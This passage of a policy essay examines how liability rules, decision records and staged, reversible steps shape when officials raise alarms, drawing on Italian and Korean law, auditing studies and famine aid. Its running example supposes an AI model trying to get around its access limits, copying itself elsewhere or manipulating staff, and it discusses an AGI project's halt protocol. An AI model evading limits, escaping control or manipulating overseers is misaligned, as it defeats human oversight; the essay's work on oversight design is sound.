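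The shield was acceptable because it was temporary and answered an exceptional need. Italy first needed public offices to help restart the economy, and later had to meet the deadlines of its recovery plan. The European Union had set aside 194.4 billion euros for the plan, payable in instalments, and Italy could lose an instalment if a project was late. The fact that officials remained liable for failing to act also counted in the shield's favour.

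The Court rejected the complaint that the rule treated officers who signed cheques better than officers who supervised them. It reasoned that supervisors can also cause a loss by acting, and that the rule would then protect them too. This addresses the unequal treatment of the two jobs but doesn't explain why someone who carelessly signs a bad cheque should be better protected than someone who carelessly fails to notice it.

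Under the judgment, Parliament may permanently limit liability to intent for a small number of officials, or for particular tasks, if the work is so risky that fear of liability systematically deters officials from acting. Officials who decide on emergency holds seem a plausible example, though the Court did not discuss them.

The decree had set the shield to expire on 31 July 2021. Rivosecchi (2026), in *Stato costituzionale e separazione dei poteri alla prova della riforma*, and the judgment together record six extensions, the last of them to 31 December 2025. The shield had already lapsed on 30 April 2025 when the government issued the decree for that last extension on 12 May, so it made the protection retroactive. Amante, in *Final assent of the Chamber of Deputies to the decree*, reports that deputies approved the decree by 140 votes to 33, with 68 abstentions. A rule meant to last about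 a year had lasted nearly five and a half, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard if legislators keep moving it.

### What replaced the shield in 2026

The Italian parliament's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026), or Law 1/2026, has been in force since 22 January 2026. It restores officials' liability for grossly negligent actions, but defines gross negligence more narrowly and limits how much they must pay.

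Under the new definition, an official is grossly negligent if they manifestly break the applicable law, misrepresent the facts, assert something that the case file indisputably rules out, or deny something that it indisputably establishes. To decide whether a breach was manifest, the court considers how clear the rule was and how serious and inexcusable the breach was. Officials who relied on prevailing case law or on the opinion of a competent authority are not grossly negligent.

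The court may not charge an official more than 30 percent of the loss, or more than twice the official's gross annual pay, unless the official intended the loss or profited from it unlawfully. If an official who earns 50,000 euros a year causes a loss of 1 million euros through gross negligence, the two caps are 300,000 and 100,000 euros, so the official pays at most 100,000. Anyone who takes a post managing public money must also buy insurance against liability for gross negligence. In serious cases, the court can suspend an official from managing public funds for six months to three years.

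Both the definition and the caps apply to omissions as well as acts, so the general difference between acting and waiting has gone.

| When the loss occurred | Officials who caused it by acting | Officials who caused it by failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to July 2020 | Liable for intent or gross negligence | Liable for intent or gross negligence |
| July 2020 to December 2025 | Liable for intent only | Liable for intent or gross negligence |
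| Since January 2026 | Liable for intent or gross negligence, with caps on the latter | Liable for intent or gross negligence, with caps on the latter |

The new definition and caps also apply to older cases still awaiting a final judgment when the law took effect.

Part of the difference remains for the recovery plan. An official who is to blame for a procedure under the plan running more than 10 percent over its time limit can be fined between 150 euros and two years' pay, even if the delay costs the state nothing. An official working to a 100-day limit therefore risks a fine from the eleventh day of delay. The measure punishes waiting but gives no special protection to acting. It also works only where someone has set a deadline, which nobody can do for noticing an unexpected danger.

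For most alarms, Law 1/2026 resembles the weaker, symmetric protection in the table of thresholds. When the evidence is ambiguous, the definition probably protects both an official who orders a hold on weak but genuine evidence and one who waits, because neither has denied an established fact. But if the file contains a certified count above the trigger, an official who denies that the trigger was reached faces a serious risk of liability.

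### The case that Law 1/2026 deters too little

Guido Rivosecchi, a professor of constitutional law at Padua, accepts that defensive bureaucracy is a problem but thinks parliament has overcorrected. Sergio Foà, a professor of administrative law at Turin, agrees. In *La riforma della Corte dei conti e della responsabilità amministrativa* (2026), he calls the caps a new form of shield, because the public must bear at least 70 percent of a loss even when a court finds gross negligence. For the official earning 50,000 euros, the public would bear 90 percent. Rivosecchi adds that in 2001 the Constitutional Court struck down a similar limit, which capped payment at a share of annual pay.

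Compulsory insurance weakens the deterrent further, because an insurer may pay even the capped amount. Rivosecchi would reserve insurance for officials whose work is especially prone to expensive mistakes. He warns that insurers left the market or charged very high premiums after a similar requirement for Italian doctors.

Supporters reply that the old system frightened officials without recovering much money. Foà quotes a senator, Zanettin, who told parliament that officials faced huge claims years after the event and that the state had little chance of collecting. Rivosecchi also mentions statistics showing that the state recovers only a small part of what the courts award. If so, the caps cost the public less than the 70 percent figure suggests. In its 2024 judgment, the Constitutional Court had suggested setting a cap, encouraging insurance and defining gross negligence more clearly.

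Law 1/2026 probably doesn't make the definition of gross negligence clearer. It leaves in place the public procurement code's own definition, which includes carelessness and a failure to make the checks normally expected of an official. The Court of Auditors' *Inaugurazione anno giudiziario 2026* (2026), an address opening the judicial year, points out that the two definitions are hard to reconcile. This matters because the Constitutional Court gave uncertainty about gross negligence as one reason for officials' fear.

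*Alla Corte costituzionale la responsabilità amministrativo contabile ridimensionata* (Foà, 2026) reports that judges had referred the law to the Constitutional Court four times by late May 2026. Three referrals challenge the caps. In the other, judges in Puglia argue that a definition built around case files could excuse careless doctors, or officers who misuse their weapons. Foà finds this argument weak, because an appeal court has since read "rules of law" broadly enough to include professional standards. In September, an appeal panel of the Court of Auditors limited the law's reach, holding in *Sentenza 30 settembre 2026, n. 159* (2026) that it does not apply to penalties for officials who make a municipality insolvent.

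The most worrying criticism for alarms is Foà's prediction of a "rush for opinions". Officials can ask the Court of Auditors for an opinion on a question of public accounting, and following the opinion rules out gross negligence. If the Court does not answer within 30 days, the law treats it as having agreed with whatever the official's administration proposed. This protection gives officials a good reason to ask before acting, even when there is no time. In the running example, the probability of danger would double more than four times in 30 days.

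### South Korea's exemption for initiative

South Korea asks whether an official was engaged in "proactive administration", rather than classifying what the official did as an act or an omission. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *Exemption for Proactive Administration* lists three conditions for escaping discipline. The official must have been serving the public interest, and must have made more effort or taken more care than expected of an average civil servant, for example by acting swiftly to solve a problem. The official must also not have committed intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence, which the ministry explains as having no personal interest in the matter and following the procedure without serious flaws.

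Officials cannot easily tell in advance whether a disciplinary committee will find that their effort was above average. The Ministry of Personnel Management's *Protection and Support for Civil Servants who Provide Proactive Civil Services* explains how they can consult auditors before acting when regulations are strict or unclear. The agency's own auditors consider the question, and the agency refers it to the national auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, if it is too complicated. An official who follows the advice normally qualifies for exemption, provided the advice concerned the same matter, the auditors had enough information, and the official had no private interest in the matter.

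The other way is to ask the agency's proactive administration committee for advice. Following that advice also protects the official from discipline, again only if the official gave the committee enough information and had nothing personal to gain. The committee shares responsibility for the decision before anyone knows how it will turn out. But if it advises waiting, it could make the official more cautious, as WHO's Emergency Committee could.

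Following the committee's advice used to protect local government officials only in audits by their own agency, and the national auditor could still find fault. In December 2025 the cabinet extended the presumption of exemption to national audits, as Asia Business Daily's *Public Officials to Face Less Audit Pressure for 'Proactive Administration'* reports. Audit bodies are to contribute to the committee's deliberations, so the national auditor has less reason to reject the result. Each agency must appoint someone to protect officials who face discipline or lawsuits for showing initiative, and will pay the criminal defence costs of officials who are acquitted.

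The same amendment now lets disaster and safety officials who had no time to consult the committee obtain its approval afterwards and still escape discipline. This suits a 72-hour hold much better than a system that requires approval first, but the official has to act without knowing whether approval will come. Suppose the official in the running example expects approval in four cases out of five, and approval removes all blame for a false alarm. The expected blame for a false alarm falls from 6 units to 1.2, and the alarm threshold is 1.22/7.2, or about 17 percent. If the official expects approval only half the time, the threshold is about 34 percent. A committee known to approve reasonable decisions will therefore lower the threshold more than one with the same powers and an uncertain record.

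Approval afterwards also gives some protection against overshoot, because a committee can refuse to excuse a hold that was based on almost no evidence. But members who already know the alarm was false may struggle to judge fairly what the official knew at the time.

### Whether officials decide faster

There seems to be no study of whether the Italian shield or the Korean exemption made officials decide sooner, or whether the extra decisions were good. The Italian shield would be hard to evaluate because it covered all public employees at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and began during a pandemic that was already disrupting public offices. Its expiry in December 2025 might have offered a test, but Law 1/2026 followed three weeks later and changed several other rules.

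In April 2025, a civic group published data on use of the exemption and of consultation with auditors at the education office in Gwangju, South Korea, which had offered both since 2020. According to Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Office of Education Shows Low Utilization of "Active Administration Immunity System"*, the office had received only two applications for exemption, both in 2021, and in each case it withdrew a warning to an institution. Consultations fell from 15 in 2020 to one in 2024, and there had been none in 2025 by the time the group published the data.

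The civic group concluded that officials were still intimidated and called for better publicity. It also suggested letting auditors apply for an exemption on an official's behalf, as some other regions do. Officials might act more boldly because the exemption exists and seldom need to claim it, so low use does not prove that they are still intimidated. The fall in consultations is harder to explain that way, because consulting the auditors protects only the officials who do it. Perhaps officials had already settled the most common questions in the first year, or did not want to draw an auditor's attention to a doubtful plan. An education office also handles few emergencies, and the figures predate the December 2025 changes.

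The government still seems to regard low use as a problem. In August 2026 Prime Minister Han Sung-sook asked ministries to publicize the new exemptions and encourage officials to use them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Han*. The head of the national auditor asked officials to see the agency as a partner in solving problems, which may take time because it still audits them.

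## Written records made at the time

The South Korean committees that review an emergency decision have to work out what the official knew when making it. A written record made at the time makes this much easier.

Critics can judge people by how things turned out (outcome accountability) or by how they decided, given what was known at the time (process accountability). Process accountability is hard to apply months later without a record, because memories have faded and everyone knows the outcome.

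### What a useful record contains

Auditors already keep such records. The American auditing standard *AS 1215*, issued by the PCAOB, requires a written record of the basis for the auditor's conclusions. Tetlock and Mellers's *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* lists the more detailed instructions that a 2007 directive gives American intelligence analysts. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives where appropriate and explain any change from earlier judgments.

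These standards mainly cover what an analyst believes. An official who can escalate also has to decide what to do, so the record should include the options, the expected harm from escalating needlessly and from failing to escalate when needed, any dissent, the reasons for the choice and a review date. Here is an invented entry for the 72-hour hold.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 14:20 |
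| Evidence | The monitor has certified three attempts by the model to get around its access limits this week. The trigger requires more than three. |
| Gaps | Sunday night's logs are missing. Nobody knows whether the third attempt could have succeeded. |
| Probability of danger | 10 percent |
| Options | Wait until Thursday for the missing logs, or order the hold now |
| Expected costs | Waiting: 10% × 99 = 9.9 units. Hold: 90% × 1 = 0.9 units. |
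| Dissent | The lead engineer blames a logging fault for the third attempt and puts the probability at 2 percent. |
| Decision and reasons | Order the hold. It costs less than waiting even if the engineer is right about the probability. |
| Review | Specialists report within 72 hours. An outside reviewer examines this entry in 30 days. |

The record should note which logs were missing, because a later reader will probably know what they contained. The official should give the probability of danger as a number, since a phrase like "some risk" fits any outcome. A single estimate of 2 percent is hard to prove wrong, but if an official makes 50 such estimates, about one of the dangers should prove real. If ten do, the official has been understating the risk.

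Recording the probability separately from the harm each mistake would do also makes exaggeration easier to spot. Tetlock and Mellers describe analysts defending themselves by saying they made "the right mistake", because overestimating an enemy does less harm than underestimating one. An official who thinks this way may inflate the probability to get a hold. If the record states the harm from both mistakes, the official doesn't need to exaggerate, because a 2 percent chance already justifies a hold.

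Relief donors could make a similar comparison. For droughts in Wajir, a district of Kenya, Bailey cites estimated costs of 85 million dollars for early action and 257 million for one emergency response. If early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money on average when the chance of a crisis is above 85/257, or about 33 percent. For southern Ethiopia the figures are 209 million and 1,614 million, and the threshold is about 13 percent. Both thresholds exclude the lives that early action might save. A donor official with this calculation on file would have a good answer if accused of wasting money on a crisis that never came.

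### How a record moves blame

If the hold proves needless, critics will know that users lost the model for three days. A written record also lets them see that the official thought there was a one-in-ten chance of danger and that waiting would have been the worse choice. An official who waited because the chance seemed to be one in a thousand can use such a record in their defence if the danger proves real.

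A record also helps when nobody can tell whether an alarm was false. Tetlock and Mellers note that a sound prediction can look wrong because people acted on it, and cite the Y2K computer bug as a still-disputed example. Specialists might repair a fault during the hold and never learn whether it would have caused harm.

Suppose the record halves the blame in the running example, from 6 to 3 units for a false alarm and from 4 to 2 for a missed warning. With the official's small share of the public's harm included, the alarm threshold becomes 3.02/7, or about 43 percent. If the probability of danger doubles weekly, the hold comes only a day or two sooner than without a record. The official benefits from fairer treatment, but a false alarm still brings more blame than a missed warning.

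A duty to record refusals does more, because officials usually have to sign something to escalate but can wait without leaving any trace. One of Bailey's interviewees described a lack of "paper trails" in aid agencies, which made it impossible to find out whether anyone had made a decision, or who. Staff often raised the alarm by email, and some may have felt they had done their duty by forwarding the message. Bailey recommends that agencies record their decisions and the reasons for them, including decisions not to respond.

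If a miss after an unexplained refusal carries 8 units of blame, the threshold for an official who would otherwise say nothing falls to 3.02/13, or about 23 percent, and the hold comes about eight days sooner than without any record. But the official can avoid this extra blame by writing an explanation, and if reviewers accept any explanation, the threshold returns to 43 percent. An entry that has to state a probability and the harm from a miss and from a hold is harder to fake. At a probability of 10 percent, an official who wants to wait must either write that waiting does the public eleven times as much harm as a hold, or write a lower probability that colleagues and later reviewers can challenge.

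The duty to record also needs a trigger, because nobody can record every alarm they did not raise. A written request from any staff member for a hold would work, as would a certified count of two attempts. In the FDIC's 2023 rule for bank examiners, the trigger is a serious concern that stays unresolved for too long.

The duty can also cause too many alarms. If an agency punishes every recorded refusal that turns out badly, it could get automatic alarms like the Italian rainfall alerts, even though a reviewer's criticism is much milder than prosecution.

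### Whether process accountability improves decisions

The calculations so far take the official's probability estimate as given, but having to explain a decision might also make that estimate better or worse.

One large experiment took place inside a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Researchers randomly assigned them to outcome, process or mixed accountability. Scores in the outcome group depended only on accuracy. In the process group, half of the score came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons, and half from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. Scores in the mixed group gave equal weight to accuracy and process.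 A comparison group received no feedback on either.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who always answers 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The table shows the score of each group's average forecast and how often readers changed their forecasts after seeing a member's written reasons.

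| Accountability | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| None | 0.41 | |

The comparison group's score is the least reliable, because its members had no training and were not part of the same random assignment. Among the other three groups, people judged only on process were the least accurate, and they fell further behind over the ten months. Their explanations were the most persuasive, but readers who changed a forecast because of one gained no more accuracy than readers persuaded by another group's explanations.

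This result is a serious objection to judging officials only by their records. But the forecasters learned the answer to a question about three times a month, so they had far more chances to learn from their mistakes than an official who faces one major alarm in a career. The mixed group did nearly as well as the outcome group, which suggests that an agency could compromise by judging each major decision on its record and separately checking officials' probabilities against results over many smaller decisions.

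Process accountability can also make people too obedient. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, gave people a task in which they learned to predict an outcome from several unreliable clues. Those accountable for process tended to follow the rules too closely, while those accountable for outcomes tended to stray too far from them. How much either error matters depends partly on how good the rules are. An obedient official does little harm when following a sound trigger, but may wait for a rule to apply when facing a danger the rules do not cover.

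*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability produced better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue added its own amount to the answer, but not when the clues mattered in combination. Many alarms require people to judge clues in combination. For example, a model's three attempts to get around access limits may matter little if it has no internet connection, but a great deal if it can copy files to outside computers.

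Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found that having to explain judgments did not make them more accurate, even in the simpler kind of task. In the first of two experiments, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous invented bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. Some had to explain 20 of their 250 practice judgments well enough for another person to reproduce them. On a scale from 0 to 50, their typical error in the final test was 6.2, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In the second experiment, 110 people did a version in which the effects of the features added up, and the typical errors were 6.2 with explanations and 5.8 without. Neither difference was evidence of a real effect.

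These results may be compatible, because De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with no accountability instructions. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that pressure over outcomes may make judgments worse, so that process accountability looks good by comparison. They also allow that 20 explanations may have been too few to change anyone's habits. Either way, an agency should not expect officials to estimate danger much better just because they have to write down their reasons.

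Writing reasons did make people slightly less confident right afterwards. That could matter for alarms, because officials who doubt themselves may pass the decision to someone else. The Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics' *Deciding for others makes us less confident* describes a 2026 study in which about 400 volunteers judged which of two circles contained more dots. They were equally accurate whether their answers affected a group's earnings or only their own, but when deciding for the group they were less confident and more willing to leave the choice to an expert. The center suggests that written rationales could help by reducing blame in hindsight, though the study did not test this. A record form with a deadline for the decision would at least stop an official's doubts from delaying it indefinitely.

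### Whether critics judge a recorded decision more fairly

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou (2025) review experiments in which people who knew of a bad outcome rated it as more foreseeable, and the defendant as more negligent, than people who did not. The bias grows with the severity of the harm. Judges show it too, though less than jurors.

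Bigus and Georgiou also describe a dispute of this kind over a missed warning. The German payments company Wirecard filed for bankruptcy in June 2020 after allegations of a 3.2 billion euro fraud. Journalists had raised questions about its accounts since 2015. When the European markets regulator criticized the German authorities for responding slowly, the panel that enforced financial reporting replied that hindsight bias had distorted the findings. Dated notes of how the panel assessed each warning would be much better evidence of whether that was true than either side's opinion.

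Supervisors judge by results even when luck plays a large part. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. The two groups had presumably played about equally well, but a narrow loss sharply lowered the ratings and tripled the rate at which players left.

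Direct tests of whether a written explanation corrects this come mostly from auditing, and their results are discouraging. Superiors reward junior auditors who follow up a suspicion and find an error, but mark them down when they follow up an equally reasonable suspicion and find nothing, much as critics blame an official for a false alarm. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tried to reduce this penalty by recording in the budget file that justified suspicion had caused the extra cost. The penalty appeared in all three of their studies, and the explanation did not reduce it in any.

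A record can even increase blame for a miss. Backof (2015), in *The Impact of Audit Evidence Documentation on Jurors' Negligence Verdicts*, found that jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when the file showed that they had considered alternative accounting treatments. That documentation made the misstatement seem more foreseeable. Reffett (2010), in *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks on Evaluators’ Assessments*, similarly found that people were more likely to hold auditors liable for missing a fraud if the auditors had identified and investigated the risk than if they had done neither. An official who investigates a danger, records doubts and decides to wait could likewise attract more blame than one who never investigated.

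Backof also found that jurors who saw the alternatives awarded lower damages when the file linked each risk to the work the auditors had done to address it. An official who records a doubt should therefore also record the response to it, such as who is recovering the missing logs and by when.

If officials' critics behave like the people in these experiments, the record will not halve both kinds of blame. The last two rows of the table show less favourable possibilities, again with invented figures.

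| Effect of the record | False alarm | Missed warning | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 6.02 | 5.98 | about 50% |
| Both kinds of blame halved | 3.02 | 3.98 | about 43% |
| Both halved, but a miss after an unexplained refusal carries blame of 8 | 3.02 | 9.98 | about 23% |
| Only blame for a miss halved | 6.02 | 3.98 | about 60% |
| Blame for a false alarm unchanged, blame for a miss raised to 6 | 6.02 | 7.98 | about 43% |

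The fourth row is the dangerous case because keeping records delays alarms when a good file excuses officials who wait but not officials who act. In the last row, the hold comes a little earlier, but only because the record makes the official worse off. This gives officials a strong motive to leave out anything that might later look like a warning.

Changing how critics use the record may work better than changing the record itself. In one auditing experiment, a simple warning about the effect of knowing the outcome was only weakly effective, but instructions stressing the seriousness of the evaluation significantly reduced the effect. *A Matter of Perspective* reports that evaluations of auditors improved when evaluators took the auditor's perspective. A reviewer could also grade the decision from the entry before learning what happened. This is difficult after a famous disaster but easy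 for most needless holds, because few people outside the agency will have heard about them.

### The business judgment rule

Company law goes further and limits judges' review of whether a decision was wise. Under the American business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a disastrous investment must first overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal interest in the deal or hardly looked at the evidence. If they cannot, the directors are not liable, however much the company lost.

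In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court enforced the condition that directors be informed. Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had seen neither the written agreement nor a valuation study. The price was well above the shares' trading price, but the court held that the directors had been grossly negligent in informing themselves. A board that had reached the same decision after reading a proper valuation would probably have kept its protection.

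In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the same court said that the rule can also protect a conscious decision not to act, but that it does not apply when directors failed to act without making a decision. Applied to the 72-hour hold, the rule would protect an official who considered the evidence and wrote down why waiting was better, but not one who left the monitor's message unread. Officials would have a reason to record their refusals, and they would not be punished for every refusal that turned out badly.

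Public officials are a harder case than directors. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may want each board to take risks, but people who live with a public danger cannot spread their risk that way. The rule also protects an informed decision to wait as fully as an informed decision to act, and like any immunity, it removes only legal blame. In 1986, after *Van Gorkom*, Delaware's legislature let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, evidently because it thought the threat to directors was still too great.

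*Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment* describes an experiment with a similar rule for auditors, which forbids jurors to second-guess judgments made in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The researchers expected jurors to blame auditors less on average, but expected the few who still found against them to award higher damages. Officials could face a similar risk, since critics may be especially harsh on someone they think has failed even a lenient test.

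### Self-protection, disclosure and time

Officials who know that someone will read the file may write it mainly to protect themselves. Tetlock and Mellers report the worry that process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts try to look rigorous instead of studying the outside world. Laboratory experiments probably understate this problem. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants usually do not know what their evaluators consider a good procedure, so they think broadly to be safe. Employees generally know what their evaluators expect and can copy the approved reasoning with little thought.

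Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. An agency could approximate this by choosing the reviewer at random from several institutions after the official has written the entry, so that the official could not tailor the reasons to a superior who dislikes holds.

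Fear of disclosure is harder to deal with. Courts, legislators and journalists may obtain the file, and Backof's jurors show why an official might prefer that it contain no doubts. But omissions are also risky. Eckstein (2025), in *Audit documentation*, warns auditors that if the file has no evidence that they considered an issue, others may conclude that they never did. McNellis, Sweeney and Dalton (2021), in *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, tested this with law students, who gave auditors credit for an undocumented check on inconsistent evidence unless the rules required them to document it.

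An official who has a duty to keep records can get into trouble for leaving something out as well as for writing it down. Which risk worries the official more will depend on who reads the file first. An agency could give the full record to an independent reviewer immediately and wait a few years before publishing any dissent in it. But courts and disaster inquiries should still have access to the file during that time.

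Record-keeping also takes time, and hindsight bias can make people spend too much time on it. In Bigus and Georgiou's model, a biased judge credits auditors with only part of the effort they have documented. Suppose, with invented figures, that x units of effort reduce investors' expected loss to 100/(1 + x). The best amount of effort is 9 units, which leaves an expected loss of 10 and a total cost of 19. If the judge credits only three-quarters of the effort, the auditor has to do 12 units to appear to have done 9. If the judge credits only a third, the auditor would need to do 27, so it is cheaper to do 9 and pay any damages. Officials who expect a mildly unfair review may similarly gather more evidence than the decision needs, while the danger grows.

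The invented entry for the hold would take perhaps 15 minutes to write. That delay matters little if the probability of danger doubles weekly, but it could matter a great deal if the model is already copying itself elsewhere. An official who orders a hold could therefore act first and write the entry within two hours, before the specialists have found anything. An official who refuses a hold has no such reason to postpone the entry and could be required to write it before the refusal takes effect, so that the paperwork delays refusals rather than holds.

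## Short, reversible steps and the restraint of reckless alarms

Letting an official order a hold first and write the entry afterwards is safe only if a needless hold does little harm. Shortening the hold reduces that harm and gives critics less to complain about. Suppose the official in the running example can order an 18-hour hold instead of a 72-hour one, and that the harm and blame from a needless hold shrink in proportion to its length. The public then loses 0.25 units instead of 1, and the official's blame falls from 6 units to 1.5. If the shorter hold averts the same harm, the official's alarm threshold is 1.505/(1.505 + 5.98), or about 20 percent. With the probability of danger doubling weekly, the official orders the hold about nine days sooner.

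The public's threshold also falls, from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent, because a false alarm now does less harm to the public. But 18 hours may not be long enough for the specialists to learn whether the danger is real. If they finish in time in only half of cases, and a real danger does its full harm in the other half, the official's threshold is about 33 percent.

### Reckless alarms and reasonable alarms that prove false

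Making alarms easier to raise also makes reckless ones easier to raise. An alarm is reckless if the available evidence puts the probability of danger below the public's alarm threshold, or if the person raising it has not honestly inquired whether there is a danger.

Reasonable alarms can prove false, and when the threshold is low, most do. If an official orders 100 separate 72-hour holds, each with a 2 percent chance that the threat is real, about 98 will be needless and do the public 98 units of harm. The other two will avert 198 units of harm. Taken together, the 100 holds leave the public better off, though a critic who counted only the false alarms would call the official reckless.

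Whether an alarm is reckless also depends on how drastic the step is. If a 30-day hold does ten times as much harm as a 72-hour one, the public's threshold for it is 10/(10 + 99), or about 9 percent. At a probability of 5 percent, ordering the 30-day hold would be reckless, even though ordering the 72-hour one would be reasonable.

Honest inquiry means checking the evidence that time allows. An official with ten minutes to decide does not have to wait for missing logs, but should read the lead engineer's message explaining why they are missing. An official who orders a hold without opening that message has acted recklessly, even if the danger turns out to be real.

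Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked Americans who had recently been under a tornado warning what a false alarm is. About 41 percent described a warning that was justified but did not come true. Another 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them thought forecasters had lied.

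### What makes a step reversible

A short step is not always reversible. In July 2020, a crew working on a dam's warning system in Washington state accidentally set off the siren in Carnation, a downstream town of about 2,000 people, along with a recorded message that the dam had failed. The siren sounded for just over 40 minutes. Years later, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident who had expected to drown still left town every Wednesday, the day of the routine siren test.

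How hard it is to restart an activity matters as much as how long it stops. A regulator can lift a temporary limit on a bank's lending, but cannot easily reassemble a bank after closing it and selling its branches. An AI company can postpone a model's release more easily than it can withdraw a model that customers already use, because some of those customers will have switched to a competitor by the time the model returns.

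Publicity can make the effects of a brief measure permanent. If a supervisor announces a three-day freeze on withdrawals from a bank, depositors may take their money out as soon as the freeze ends, and even a sound bank may fail. A secret three-day inspection leaves the bank as it was. But secrecy protects officials who order inspections carelessly or to harm someone. A sensible compromise is to tell an independent reviewer about every secret step immediately and tell the public later.

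Some effects fall on people who had no part in the decision. During the Tuscan earthquake alarm of 2013, staff moved patients out of hospitals and care homes. The mayors could call off the alarm, but that would not undo any harm the move had done to frail patients. Similarly, a hold on an AI model that a hospital uses to read scans could delay a diagnosis. The hospital needs a substitute it can switch to before anyone gets the power to order such a hold.

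A temporary measure can also last because someone keeps extending it, as Italian legislators did with the liability shield.

### How many mistakes early famine aid can afford

Relief donors can estimate the cost of acting on a false alarm. Bailey cites estimates for droughts in Wajir and Southern Ethiopia from a study for the British aid ministry. By these estimates, donors could fund early action needlessly three times in Wajir, at a cost of 255 million dollars, before spending as much as on one emergency response. In Southern Ethiopia, they could do so nearly eight times.

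This count is slightly too high, because donors who always act early also pay for early action when the crisis does come. Allowing for that, they break even with about two needless responses for every useful one in Wajir, and between six and seven in Southern Ethiopia.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Wajir | Southern Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Early action, one drought | 85 | 209 |
| Emergency response, one drought | 257 | 1,614 |
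| Emergency cost divided by early cost | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Needless responses per useful one at break-even | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Early action over 20 years | 214 | 734 |
| Emergency response over 20 years | 606 | 3,800 |

The 20-year figures assume a drought every five years and discount future costs. By these figures, the emergency response in Southern Ethiopia costs about five times as much as early action, rather than nearly eight times. Early action still saves more than 1,000 dollars per person helped in both places.

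The comparison leaves out the lives that early action might save and any good that early aid does in a year without a crisis, such as veterinary care that keeps a family's animals healthy. Including either would make mistakes look more tolerable.

The comparison also leaves out factors that weaken the case for early action. It assumes that early action replaces the emergency response completely. If a quarter of the emergency cost remained, early action in Wajir would pay for itself only when the probability of crisis was at least about 44 percent, up from about 33 percent. Money spent on a crisis that never comes cannot feed hungry people elsewhere, and a false alarm may make donors less willing to believe the next warning. Bailey notes that studies of this kind are few and depend heavily on local conditions.

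Donors can reduce the cost of a mistake by committing money in stages. Bailey recommends starting with no-regrets measures, then paying for more as the evidence improves. If the first stage in Wajir cost 10 million dollars (an invented figure), one emergency response would cost as much as about 25 unnecessary first stages.

The UN's relief fund already works in stages, as *Anticipatory action* explains. For sudden disasters such as floods, one trigger releases money to prepare and a second releases money to act, which is set aside until then. For droughts, the fund pays for different activities at different times, using the best forecast available at each point.

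### A staged pause for a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a project that does not yet exist, in which the US government would take control of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at every kind of intellectual work). Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run (the computation that produces a model) if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger, such as a model trying to break out of its training environment.

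The employee would tell one designated contact, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee would send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say on whether to resume.

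Under this arrangement, the employee answers for the brief halt, and whoever extends it answers for the additional delay. It also limits the time lost to mistakes. If 200 employees each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a needless halt in any week, the project would have about ten a year. It would lose about ten hours of training if each halt lasted an hour, but about a month if each lasted 72 hours.

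Hastings-Woodhouse cites precedents from industry. Workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cable to stop the line when they suspect a fault. Stop-work programmes in construction and manufacturing let employees refuse dangerous work, but the legal right behind them protects employees only when they refuse their own tasks, and not when they stop other people's work.

An employee might also use the power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a halt and having the compliance or risk team review the request quickly. That would make sabotage harder, but it would also slow the response to a model that became dangerous within minutes. Because nobody can yet rule out such a model, Hastings-Woodhouse thinks an immediate halt is the more cautious choice and relies on senior approval after the first hour to limit abuse.

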